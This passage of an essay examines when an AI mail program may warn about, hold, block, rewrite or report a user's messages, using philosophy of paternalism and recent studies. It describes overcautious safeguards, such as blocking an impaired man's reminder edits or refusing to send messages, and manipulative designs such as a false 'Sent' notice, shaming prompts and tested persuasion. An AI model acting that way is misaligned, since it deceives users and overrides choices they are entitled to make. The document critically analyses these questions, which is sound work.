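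The expiry date protects against outdated instructions, which worried both the bipolar patients and the people in Scholten and colleagues' comparison. In six months the employee may have a different manager or a better reason to leave.

### Three ways to release a held message

An instant override turns the hold into a reconsideration prompt. This is the safest choice when the program has made a mistake, but it protects least against messages sent in anger. Most Twitter users ignored their prompts, and the phone users lost much of the benefit of the limits they had set themselves by snoozing them. A prompt might work better if it showed something the employee had written on a calmer day, such as "You lost a reference over the last one of these."

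A delayed override makes the employee ask, wait and then confirm. Schelling observes that compulsory delays in law mainly guard against impulses that pass before the delay is over. A delay suits the resignation well because it tests how long the wish lasts, and the program doesn't have to judge whether resigning is wise. Without the confirmation, the employee could start the timer and let the email go out while still furious.

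Any choice of delay length is a guess. A ten-minute delay made a large difference in Grimm and Mengel's small bargaining experiment, but participants filled in questionnaires while they waited. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned phone users snooze delays of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and gave others no snooze. This is nearly the comparison a designer needs, but the main analysis combines the groups.

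The third option is to let a trusted friend decide whether to release the message, as the Russian's wife controlled the document. A friend may know that the employee has another job lined up, or that they say the same thing every week. A friend can also hear things in the employee's voice that a program can't infer from a draft. But a friend may be asleep, may give in to avoid a quarrel, or may have interests of their own. A spouse who depends on the employee's salary is a poor choice for that last reason. Scholten and colleagues list undue influence by relatives among the risks of psychiatric directives.

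Asking a friend to release an email also reveals that one is being held. The program can limit what the friend learns by sending only "Please call me about a held message" and leaving the employee to decide how much to explain. For most people the delayed override is probably the better main route, because it works at any hour and involves nobody else. An employee who wants a friend's help can add it as a second option. A call might then release the email within five minutes, and if nobody answers, the 20-minute wait still applies.

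## When may an AI intervene without being asked?

Without being asked, an AI may warn a sender about almost any message, but it needs a much better reason to hold one. Concern for the sender can justify a short hold when the message could do them serious harm and they may not realise what they are doing. A block that the sender can't override is rarely acceptable unless it protects somebody else.

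The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not reason enough. He still allowed an officer to seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn them back if there was no time to warn them. Mill saw no real loss of liberty in this, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the person does not desire to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg points out in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that the person might want to fall, and that on Mill's view the officer must then give the warning and let them go.

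Feinberg's version of soft paternalism generalises from the bridge example. It allows other people to stop someone from harming themselves only if the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. A hard paternalist would sometimes keep the walker off the bridge even after learning that the walker knows the danger and accepts it.

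Mill's bridge example supports email holds less than it seems to. His officer uses force because there is no time to give a warning, but a program that can hold an email can also show the sender a warning. If the employee is about to send the resignation to the whole company by mistake, that warning is enough. A defender of holds has to argue that an angry person can read a warning without taking it in.

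### Is an angry choice voluntary?

That argument has some merit. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) lists conditions that can make a choice less than perfectly voluntary, including rage, fatigue, alcohol and severe time pressure. He also thinks that someone can know a risk as a fact without grasping it emotionally. The employee at 23:40 is tired and furious, and may understand the risk to next month's rent only as a fact.

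But Feinberg regards perfect voluntariness as an impossibly high standard that hardly any real choice meets. Anger doesn't always make a choice involuntary. In his example, we decide in anger to stop doing favours for someone who has wronged us, and that decision plainly need not be involuntary. Similarly, the employee's anger at a manager who cut their hours may be a response to a good reason for resigning, and they might make the same choice when calm.

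Feinberg's solution is that the graver, likelier and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others leave it alone. If somebody spreads cherry jam on toast thinking it is strawberry, a bystander may mention it but should not take the knife away. If they are putting arsenic on their eggs, the bystander must step in and find out whether they know what it is. Sending a sarcastic email to a friend is much closer to the jam case. A resignation is more serious because the employee may lose their income and the employer may refuse to take them back, although most people who quit a job find another.

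This gives an AI some grounds for checking a resignation, and Feinberg also limits what it may check. If a risk looks unreasonable because there is a safer way to the same goal, and the person doesn't know about it, their choice is less voluntary until someone tells them. A program could say, "Your contract pays a bonus to anyone still employed on Friday," and ask again. But if the risk looks unreasonable only because the goal doesn't seem worth it, interfering would replace the person's values with somebody else's. The program should not decide that a steady salary matters more than getting away from this manager.

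The same reasoning limits how long a hold can last, because the hold is justified only until the program has checked the employee's choice. Pointing out the bonus takes a minute, but finding out whether the decision outlasts the first rush of anger takes longer. Ten to 20 minutes seems about the most that this purpose can justify, provided the program then asks again and accepts the reply. That figure is a judgement, because neither Mill nor Feinberg gives one and the experimental evidence on waiting is limited. An unrequested overnight hold is much harder to defend. By two in the morning the employee may have confirmed the decision three times, and the program is then holding the message until they change their mind rather than checking their choice.

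Even a short delay in sending an email is justified only when there is doubt about whether the user's choice is voluntary. Malm (2005) quotes Feinberg's view that sovereignty over one's own life is "an all or nothing concept", so even a small interference with a voluntary choice is illegitimate. If the program has evidence that an employee has been revising a resignation letter for three weeks and has a signed offer from another firm, there is no remaining doubt that the choice is voluntary, and the program should send the email at once.

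One weakness of soft paternalism is that it treats impulsive choices as less authentically the person's own. Arneson argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that people can have a settled disposition to decide impetuously. Some employees have quit every job in a temper and are happy with how that turned out. A guard that treats their temper as a malfunction misjudges them, and the program can't tell from a single email whether the writer is one of them.

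### Nudging the sender instead

Leaving every option open may not be enough for a designer to avoid paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, counts an act as paternalistic only if it interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy. A plain warning doesn't interfere with either, but a silent rewrite probably does, even though the user still decides whether to send the message, because Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference.

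Dworkin concedes that interference is the hardest part of the definition to specify. If a wife hides her sleeping pills from a suicidal husband, it isn't obvious that she has limited his liberty. It is similarly unclear whether a mail program limits its user's liberty by putting the "send now" button two menus deep.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "paternalism" more loosely. They argue that people make bad decisions in predictable ways, and that whoever presents a choice should arrange it so that people are more likely to get what they themselves want. They call such an arrangement a nudge if it forbids nothing and doesn't significantly change anyone's financial incentives. The standard example is enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. For the resignation email, a mail program could show a large button marked "Send at 8 a.m."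 and a small one marked "Send now".

One objection to this nudge is that an employee who presses the large button because it is large has not thought about the job any more carefully. According to the encyclopedia, defaults rely on people's tendency to stay with whatever they are given, and their success may even reinforce that tendency. But telling people about a default doesn't necessarily weaken it. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default was just as effective when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. So the program could at least explain why the morning button is larger.

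Thaler and Sunstein also argue that some arrangement of choices is unavoidable, so designers may as well pick a helpful one. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, objects that people can face choices nobody arranged, just as they can live in old cities nobody planned. He adds that reliable framing effects are hard to find, and cites a paper that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The comparison with cities doesn't help much here, because somebody always designs the send button, but it does show that having to design the button doesn't justify a whole programme of steering users.

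Koralus worries more about scale. A company that steers millions of people through thousands of small choices could reduce their lives to what he calls "autocomplete", even if each nudge is mild. Suppose a large email provider's morning button makes resignations 2% rarer. No single employee has much to complain about, but the provider has shifted the balance between workers and employers across a country without anyone voting for it. He would rather have AI ask people questions that help them think. A good question for the employee might be, "What do you want your manager to do after reading this?"

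### Overruling a decision the sender has made

Arneson defends going further. He finds it implausible that any right should hold whatever the consequences. A right against theft covers even a spare shirt button, but nobody would let a disaster happen to protect a button. Rights against paternalism likewise cover everything from a seat belt law, which barely restricts drivers' choices, to a religious government that dictates nearly every decision. When the interference is tiny and the person stands to lose a great deal without it, Arneson thinks an absolute ban on paternalism is fanaticism. Sarah Conly defends coercion in *Against Autonomy* (2012), arguing mainly that people often fail to reach their own goals unless somebody makes them.

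Arneson's argument is convincing as a point about rights. It would permit a compulsory delay of a few minutes if that reliably saved people from ruin. But seat-belt laws are reasonable because nearly all drivers want to survive a crash and crash statistics show that belts help. Nobody has comparable figures on whether people who resign by email at night would have been better off staying. The interference also stops being tiny when an email program delays every heated email that millions of people write.

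Pope lists further standard objections to hard paternalism, including that people are usually the best judges of their own good and that they develop by making choices. The argument about development applies fairly well to messages. Someone who sends a furious email and has to apologise for it learns something about their temper, and a guard that catches every outburst prevents that. This is an argument for letting small mistakes through, but not mistakes that could lose someone their home.

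Intervening unasked also raises the question of who would be overruling the user. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, notes that an AI's view of a person's long-term flourishing could conflict with that person's preferences, and asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. The company behind a mail program has no electoral mandate to decide who should keep their job, unlike a legislature that requires seat belts. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational AI as a fiduciary, an adviser with a duty to put the client's interests first. Using the example of a user who asks for tips on the best vape, it grants that such a duty could make an AI overbearing and concludes that a fiduciary should give guidance while respecting the user's choices, as a good solicitor does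 when a client insists on a bad settlement.

The company also can't treat the employee's later thanks as permission for the guard to act, though they are useful for judging how well it works. Arneson imagines young adults who choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people usually regret having started. Their later regret doesn't make the original choice involuntary, so stopping them would still be hard paternalism.

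### Angry messages that ought to go

Some angry messages should go out quickly. A tenant with a baby may be complaining for the third time about a broken boiler. An accountant may be refusing to backdate invoices: "No. I won't do it, and don't ask me again." A woman may be writing to her sister: "He hit me again last night and I'm finally telling someone." A tone detector could flag all three messages. The anger in each is a reasonable response to what has happened, and it may be what got the message written after months of silence.

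Intervening here does harm that would not show up in a count of prevented insults. A warning such as "This sounds hostile. Are you sure?" implies that the tenant's manners are the problem. The woman may take it as yet another demand that she keep quiet, and give up on sending her message. If an AI says anything about such a message, it should help the sender succeed, perhaps by suggesting that the tenant add the dates of the earlier complaints.

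A calm message doesn't reliably show a free choice either. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI, warns that a person under coercion may state a decision firmly, so apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy. Suppose the same woman writes to the police a week later, in two composed sentences, to withdraw her statement while her husband stands behind her. That message is far less voluntary than the angry one, but a system designed to detect anger would not stop it.

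*Situating Vulnerability* proposes that systems consider how a person reached a decision, including whether they had real alternatives and could disagree. A mail program can seldom tell. If a husband is forcing his wife to write to the police, the program can't see him, and a pop-up asking "Is someone making you write this?" could put her in danger if he reads it. A police officer who receives the message can speak to her alone, which is probably a better safeguard.

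### Dementia, mania and drink

Mill's principle applies to adults who can use their judgement. He excluded children, the delirious and people in a state of excitement or absorption that prevents them from reflecting. Dementia, mania and drink can have that effect, but to very different degrees. A person may also be fit to make one decision and unfit to make another. Feinberg remarks, for example, that somebody with a serious intellectual disability can have a perfectly voluntary preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla.

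Some systems ignore such differences. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment used AI systems, mostly for health and daily routines. The researchers interviewed 31 participants and learned about the other 14 from doctors and relatives. When one 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the system required a family member's confirmation and would not continue without scanning a second person's face.

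It's hard to see what danger justified that. Another man with mild impairment objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide himself, and said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman complained that the safeguards had turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people. Meng and colleagues found such tensions among nearly all participants with mild impairment.

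People with severe impairment rarely complained, or their carers reported no complaints. One carer said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. The safeguards may have fitted these people better, but Meng and colleagues warn that patients may also have lost the ability to notice or challenge a restriction, or that carers may have been dealing with the inconvenience for them. A lack of complaints from the most restricted people is therefore poor evidence that the restrictions are right.

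The study used interviews and did not measure how many mistakes the safeguards prevented, so it can't settle how strict they should be. It also concerned health apps more than messages. Still, Feinberg's sliding standard is easy to apply to messages. Suppose a man with mild dementia emails his brother to complain about the food at his day centre. The program should send the email, however muddled it is. If he writes to his bank to ask it to move his savings to a man he met last week, the program could hold the email and ask him to say in his own words what will happen to the money. If he can't, it should put him in touch with a person before sending the email.

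That person should not automatically be a relative. Some systems described to Meng and colleagues sent abnormal health data directly to carers, and one woman's son had configured some of her settings. Relatives are often the best help available, but a son who expects to inherit has a financial interest in what his father does with his savings. A relative with legal authority over someone's finances may approve a transfer, but that authority gives them no right to vet the person's letters to friends.

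Mania is a harder case because it can last for weeks. Suppose that at four in the morning a woman emails 30 relatives, inviting them to put their savings into a company she founded an hour ago. A short hold and a question about the money would be reasonable. But if she confirms every time that she wants to send the emails, a program that kept holding them until she recovered would control her correspondence for as long as a court-appointed guardian might, without a doctor's assessment or any right of appeal. The emails also don't establish that she is manic, since someone organising a funeral might send as many at that hour. The people in the bipolar survey who favoured advance directives were asking for something they could write themselves while well. Without such a directive, the program should fall back on warnings, and doctors or courts should make any stronger decision.

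Drunkenness usually passes by morning, so holding a message until then could in principle show what the sender really wants. In Feinberg's example, a very drunk man is about to jump into water. If it is a shallow but icy pond, a passer-by might only warn him that it will be unpleasant. If it is a dangerous stream, the passer-by must question him carefully before letting him jump. Most drunken messages are closer to the first case. Some are urgent, such as "can you pick me up im too drunk to drive", and a program that delays messages with typing errors would hold the one it should send fastest. Typing errors also come from dyslexia and cold hands. Unless there is good evidence that the sender is drunk and the stakes are high, a program that wasn't asked to guard against drunken messages should do no more than ask the sender to confirm.

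### Children

According to the encyclopedia, Mill puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with a sane adult, but on whoever objects to the interference when it involves a child. *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?* (2007) applies Feinberg's test of voluntariness to children and to adults who lack mental capacity. This makes sense for children because they often don't know the facts they need to make an informed choice.

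A 13-year-old who is about to send their address to a "boy of 14" from an online game is like the person in Mill's example who starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. The teenager doesn't know who will read the message and can't take the address back. An AI can reasonably hold the message until a responsible adult has looked at it, and few teenagers would have good reason to object ten years later. The warnings on intimate images discussed earlier are a milder response to a similar danger.

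If the same child writes "I hate you, never talk to me again" to a best friend, the case for a hold is weak. Feinberg observes that after a certain age even children must stop being treated as children, or they will never become responsible adults. An intervention that suits a child of seven would insult a 16-year-old. People learn to quarrel largely by falling out with friends and making up. A prompt may do no harm, but a program that reworded every such message would leave the child with less practice at quarrelling by 18 than a child without a phone.

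Involving an adult usually means involving a parent, which is normally right but can be disastrous. A child must be able to write to a teacher about violence at home without the program copying in the father. Any system that alerts parents to worrying messages therefore needs to exempt messages that seek help, and send them to somebody independent of the family instead.

### Protecting other people

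If a man writes to his former wife that he will burn her house down, a program that stops the message protects her rather than him, so it is not paternalistic. Whether his rage is voluntary hardly matters; a calm and fully considered threat is, if anything, worse. *On Liberty* holds that once conduct damages other people's interests, society has jurisdiction over it and may discuss whether interfering would do more good than harm. This does not mean that every hurtful message should be blocked. Mill added that people may hurt others without violating their rights, in which case public disapproval is a fair response but legal punishment is not.

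For Feinberg, a harm that can justify restricting liberty must both set back someone's interests and violate their rights. The employee's resignation sets back the manager's interests, perhaps badly, but the manager has no right to the employee's labour for ever. An honest bad review of a restaurant likewise sets back the owner's interests without violating anyone's rights. Feinberg also holds that people can't be wronged by what they fully consent to, such as the insults two friends have happily traded for 20 years. A filter that blocks those insults to spare the friend who enjoys them is paternalistic towards the recipient. The encyclopedia calls this "impure" paternalism because it restricts one person to protect another who has agreed to the risk.

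The types of wrongful message differ in what an AI would need to know to recognise them:

- **Threats** depend on whether the sender means them. "I'm going to kill you" is an everyday remark between brothers, so the words alone are weak evidence. A named place and time, or a court order against contact, adds a good deal.
- **Harassment** often lies in the number of messages. The fortieth friendly note to a woman who has asked a man to stop writing contains nothing that a tone detector would flag, but a program with access to the outbox can count to 40.
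- **Fraud** depends on facts outside the message. An invoice with new bank details may be a swindle, or the supplier may have changed banks.
- **Leaked secrets** depend on the recipient. An engineer who sends failed safety tests to a competitor may be stealing, while one who sends the same file to the regulator may be saving lives.

The program will often be unsure whether a message is harmful. Blocking a message makes sense when the evidence is strong and the message itself would cause the harm, as with a password list going to a stranger. When the evidence is weak, it is better to ask the sender, even though a determined fraudster will lie.

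### Declining, blocking and reporting

An assistant can refuse to help with a message without stopping anyone from sending it. If the man asks a chatbot to make his threat more frightening and it declines, he can still write the threat himself. But a mail program that won't deliver what he has typed stops him from doing something he could otherwise do, and is more like a postal worker who opens the letter and throws it away.

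Declining to write a message needs less justification than blocking one. An assistant might reasonably refuse to write a smear about a colleague even when the evidence is far too weak to justify a block. Sunstein doubts that the general distinction between acts and omissions makes sense, but Koralus replies that a liberal government has to make it, since it must leave people free to do many things that it may not do itself. A company that carries other people's mail has to make the same distinction.

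Declining can still do harm, though. A blind man who dictates all his email through one assistant, or a woman who can write the local language only with its help, may have no other practical way to send a message. For them, a refusal has the same effect as a block and needs the same justification. A refusal also amounts to a block if the assistant doesn't disclose it. An assistant that declines should say so clearly and return the text so that the sender can use another service.

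Reporting a draft to a third party is different from blocking it. A successful block prevents the harm the message itself would do, so the only remaining reason to report is evidence that the sender will do harm in some other way. "I'll be outside your school on Monday with my dad's gun" may well be such evidence. An unsent insult isn't, and people who type angry messages to calm down and then delete them have so far harmed nobody. A report can bring armed police to someone's door or end their career, and the company can't undo that by apologizing.

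Doing nothing can also be wrong. Feinberg argues that the law may reasonably require people to carry out easy rescues, partly because a failure to act can itself be a cause of harm. If that is right, a company whose staff have read a specific and believable plan to kill can't excuse itself by saying that it only runs a mail service. It should report the plan to someone able to protect the victim, and disclose no more of the sender's correspondence than is needed for that protection. If there is time, a human should decide whether to report, because a program that misreads a joke in one message in 100,000 would still report innocent people every day on a large network. Embarrassing or immoral messages, which are much more common than murder plans, are not grounds for a report.

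### Tools that employers and courts impose

An employer has good reason to check the tone of some staff emails. A rude reply to a customer goes out under the company's name, so the company may fairly ask a support agent to revise it. It can say openly that it is protecting the business and the customer, which is a better justification than a pretended concern for the agent's feelings.

This interest weakens when the message concerns the employer. The manager who receives the resignation email has cut the employee's hours after a report of a safety fault, so a company filter that delays or softens the email protects the party with something to hide. A filter that reported flagged drafts to the personnel department would be worse, because staff would stop writing complaints long before they learned how accurate it was. A defensible tone-checker would cover messages to customers, leave out complaints,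 resignations and anything to a union or regulator, and keep drafts private. Staff would also be told that it was running. The limits matter more than this notice, because most people can't leave a job over a tone-checker, so knowing about it isn't the same as consenting to it.

Family courts sometimes order separated parents to communicate through a co-parenting app, and some of these apps flag hostile wording before a parent sends it. The justification is the court order rather than the parents' agreement. The order protects the other parent and the children, and it comes from a judge who has heard both sides and can change it later. This gives the app an authority that no mail company has, but only within the terms of the order. An order to use the app does not by itself allow the software to decide what counts as abuse.

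Tone is a particularly bad guide in such families. A controlling father may write courteous messages that change the handover time every week, and the mother may be furious by her tenth reply. Software that scores only her wording would make her look like the aggressor in a record that a court might later read. A message such as "She came back with bruises again, what did you DO?" needs to go through immediately and intact. The app could suggest removing an insult, but it shouldn't hold the message or change the allegation.

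### What people accept

People seem to tolerate unrequested help better than unrequested action. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of how 305 participants responded to AI assistants with different degrees of initiative across 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted fully autonomously. "Soft" here probably means gentle, which is not quite Feinberg's sense. On a natural reading, prompts and suggested rewrites would count as soft paternalism, while silent rewrites and blocks would count as fully autonomous action.

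The participants resisted the fully autonomous actions but didn't always think these actions reduced their autonomy. They may have had other objections, such as a fear of mistakes, or they may have had trouble recognising a loss of control when it came as a convenience. Mihale-Wilson raises the latter worry about assistants that act without the user's awareness. People's acceptance of an intervention is therefore weak evidence that it respects them, as the silence of Meng's most impaired patients also suggests.

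*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found something similar when students let a general-purpose AI agent carry out tasks for them, including writing and sending an email. Most participants thought the email was adequate or good, but many were uncomfortable that the agent had sent it without checking with them. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a guardrail should have made it wait for a person to review the text. The researchers call this "delegation regret" and attribute it to a gap between what the agent did and what the user felt they had authorised.

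This is a rare case of people wanting an interruption they had not asked for and had arguably ruled out. The students wanted it because they had not yet read the words that would go out under their names. The employee at 23:40, however, wrote every word of the resignation and has read it several times. Asking the employee to look it over therefore offers much less, and refusing to send it takes away the decision that the students were so keen to keep.

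## When does an intervention become manipulation?

An intervention becomes manipulation when it bypasses the sender's judgment instead of informing it. A pop-up with a made-up statistic about late-night regret is manipulative under any of the leading accounts. Other cases are harder. Displaying a notice could keep a mail program from being manipulative under one definition but not under another.

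### Hidden influence, mistakes and indifference

The most influential definition of manipulation is intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*). An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. In his view, manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of these standards. His later version, the Mistake Account, also covers pressure, such as nagging someone until they give in against their better judgment.

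In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but the influencer didn't choose it to show people their reasons. For example, a fraudster who poses as a parent's child in distress will use whatever gets the parent to pay. Klenk calls this indifference, and it doesn't require a plan to trick anyone.

Suppose the program openly tells the employee, "You should be ashamed of this email." In a similar example from Klenk, a health assistant shames a user for ordering a meal. Susser and colleagues wouldn't count this as successful manipulation, because the employee can see the guilt trip and allow for it. They suspect that open guilt trips are mostly failed attempts at hidden ones. This is the least convincing part of their account, since a guilt trip often works on people who know what is happening. For Noggle, the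 prompt is manipulative if it aims to produce more shame than the email deserves. For Klenk, it depends on whether the designer chose the prompt because they thought the employee had a reason to be ashamed, or just because they found that shame stops people from sending emails.

Suppose the program displays "Sent" but secretly holds the email for ten minutes, then lets the employee choose whether to send it. The employee has calmed down and cancels with relief. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, but they also distinguish exploiting a weakness from correcting one, and this delay arguably corrects one. On Noggle's account, the employee's brief false belief that the email has gone is still a mistake. Klenk's account could be the least likely to count the delay as manipulation, if the designer wanted to give the employee time to see their reasons clearly. Even so,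 the "Sent" message was a lie, and the employee may already have told their partner that they've resigned. The program could give the employee the same ten minutes while showing that the email is on hold.

In a third prompt, the company truthfully tells the employee that the job market is poor this month. It chose this message because, of the 40 it tested, this one stopped the most resignations. The prompt is open and true, and it is clearly manipulative only on Klenk's account. One objection is that a friend could send the employee the same sentence without manipulating anyone, so the employee can't tell from the screen whether the prompt is manipulative. But the company can tell from its own records, which makes Klenk's question useful for designers. They also need a rule against lying, because people can lie with good motives.

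Good motives don't fully excuse manipulation either. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may be right to do this on balance, but helping her honestly would still have been better. Similarly, a guard that the employee validly set up at noon may hold the email at 23:40 as agreed, but that agreement doesn't permit it to frighten the employee with invented consequences.

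### When suggestions change the writer's mind

AI writing suggestions can change what people think as well as what they write. In the main early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote unaided, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

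People with the slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in any given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts in attitude were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

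Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this in two experiments published in March 2026. The first, on standardised testing in schools, had 1,485 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. Opinions also shifted among the assistant's users who accepted none of its suggested words, about 30% of the group.

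The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks beforehand on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. This fixed a weakness of the 2023 study, which asked people only at the end what they had thought before they wrote. Participants moved from their own earlier views towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't move. Neither warning some participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling others about it afterwards reduced the shift.

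Four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 study, so a replication by another laboratory would be useful. It is also unclear whether the shift lasts. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it is manipulation only if somebody intended the slant, and a commercial model may be slanted by accident.

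Timing may explain part of the effect. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause in typing, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then put their effort into judging and developing the AI's idea instead of finding their own. Topics the AI raised were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit.

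This is a good reason for an email guard to stay silent until the draft is finished. Someone who has already written that their hours were cut after they reported a safety fault is harder to influence. The employee probably has firmer views about their manager than most people have about fracking, so the effect on a resignation may be smaller. But people are often unsure whether their anger is justified, and an assistant could sway their judgment about that.

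An experiment on personal quarrels is closer to that situation. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered how much they trusted the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were, or on their willingness to apologise or make amends.

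The results don't rule out a small benefit from the banner, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations on how right people felt. The chatbot also flattered everyone in the study, including the control group, so the study didn't directly measure how much influence the banner could have removed. Still, a person can evidently know that an assistant flatters people and still believe what it told them.

### What unsent drafts reveal

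A program that checks an employee's messages before they go out also reads drafts the employee never sends. Over a year, these might include a resignation, a plea to a former partner, and the first line of a confession to a sister, none of which would appear in an archive of sent mail. The employee probably assumes that deleting a draft destroys it, and the people in the keyboard study who typed messages just to vent would have assumed the same.

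To detect hot states, the program has to record when its user is angry, drunk or exhausted, and those records also show when the user is vulnerable. Susser and colleagues recount that an Australian newspaper exposed internal Facebook documents in 2017 about the company's alleged ability to detect from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers, but didn't deny that it could. A lender could use the same signal that triggers a hold on a late-night email to choose when to offer an expensive loan.

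Improving such a guard makes the privacy problem worse. To learn which messages people regret, the operator has to keep their drafts and find out what happened next. Those records would interest the user's employer, a recruiter, or an opposing lawyer in a later dispute.

### Who gains when a message stays unsent

The operator may have its own reasons for wanting a message softened or stopped. Suppose the employee writes to the mail company to cancel a subscription, and the guard replies, "This sounds abrupt. Why not sleep on it?" The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such deliberate obstacles "sludge". The same words might be fair advice about an email to a friend, so the conflict of interest is hard to see from any single prompt.

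*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) pays special attention to hidden influence that favours the AI, its designers or a third party over the user. Its example is a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement, which might withhold information about the risks of too much exercise. A message guard trained the same way might keep an angry user talking about a quarrel that one short email would have ended.

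An intervention can become manipulative without anyone at the company planning it. Klenk describes software that tests several designs and automatically adopts the most effective one. If the company measures success by how many heated messages people abandon, such software could adopt a prompt that shames users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that, without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people unintentionally.

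Rewarding a guard for accurately predicting regret is only a partial answer, because the guard could raise its score by persuading people that they ought to feel regret. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) notes that recommender systems may have a similar incentive to make their users more predictable.

### Whose anger gets filtered

Softening every angry email might harm public debate, even though softening one does little harm. If 40 nurses write to a hospital's managers about dangerous staffing levels and a filter softens every message, the managers will read 40 mild concerns. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) provides some evidence on the direction of the change. In its main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote political paragraphs with and without AI, and 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing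 which had been written with AI.

AI help with political paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry on 100-point scales, but also 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Similar help might make a resignation politer but more final than the employee meant, though the effects may differ for workplace complaints.

Tone detection also treats some groups worse than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the human ratings used for training. Annotators rated these tweets as less offensive when the researchers told them about the dialect. Current language models may do better, but an operator should test that before letting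 one delay people's messages. Otherwise some users will face more false alarms because of their dialect.

Rewriting can erase such differences instead of penalising them. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI help roughly quadrupled the odds that readers thought the writer was a native English speaker, and slightly raised the odds that they thought the writer was White. Some immigrants applying for jobs would welcome the first effect. But writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their background, and a sender who wants help with an insult hasn't asked for that change.

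### Can later endorsement catch it?

Asking senders whether they approve of an intervention once they are calm, a test called later endorsement, catches a good deal of manipulation. An employee will probably object on learning that the "Sent" notice was false, or that the company tested 40 ways of keeping people in their jobs. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover manipulation feel "played". The program should therefore explain what it did, why, and who gained before it asks for approval, because a sender asked only "Are you glad you didn't send that email?" would be judging just the outcome.

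The program may have changed the standards the sender uses to judge it. Suppose that for six months it has told an employee that their complaints come from tiredness, and has suggested gentler versions. The employee now believes this and thanks the program whenever it holds a message. The approval is sincere, but the program helped produce it, so it isn't independent evidence that the program was right.

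The experiments make this worry realistic. Most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Röttger and colleagues' writers strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of those said it reflected their opinion better. They may sometimes have been right, since people don't always express themselves well. But when asked directly, they also objected to several of the distortions the AI had introduced.

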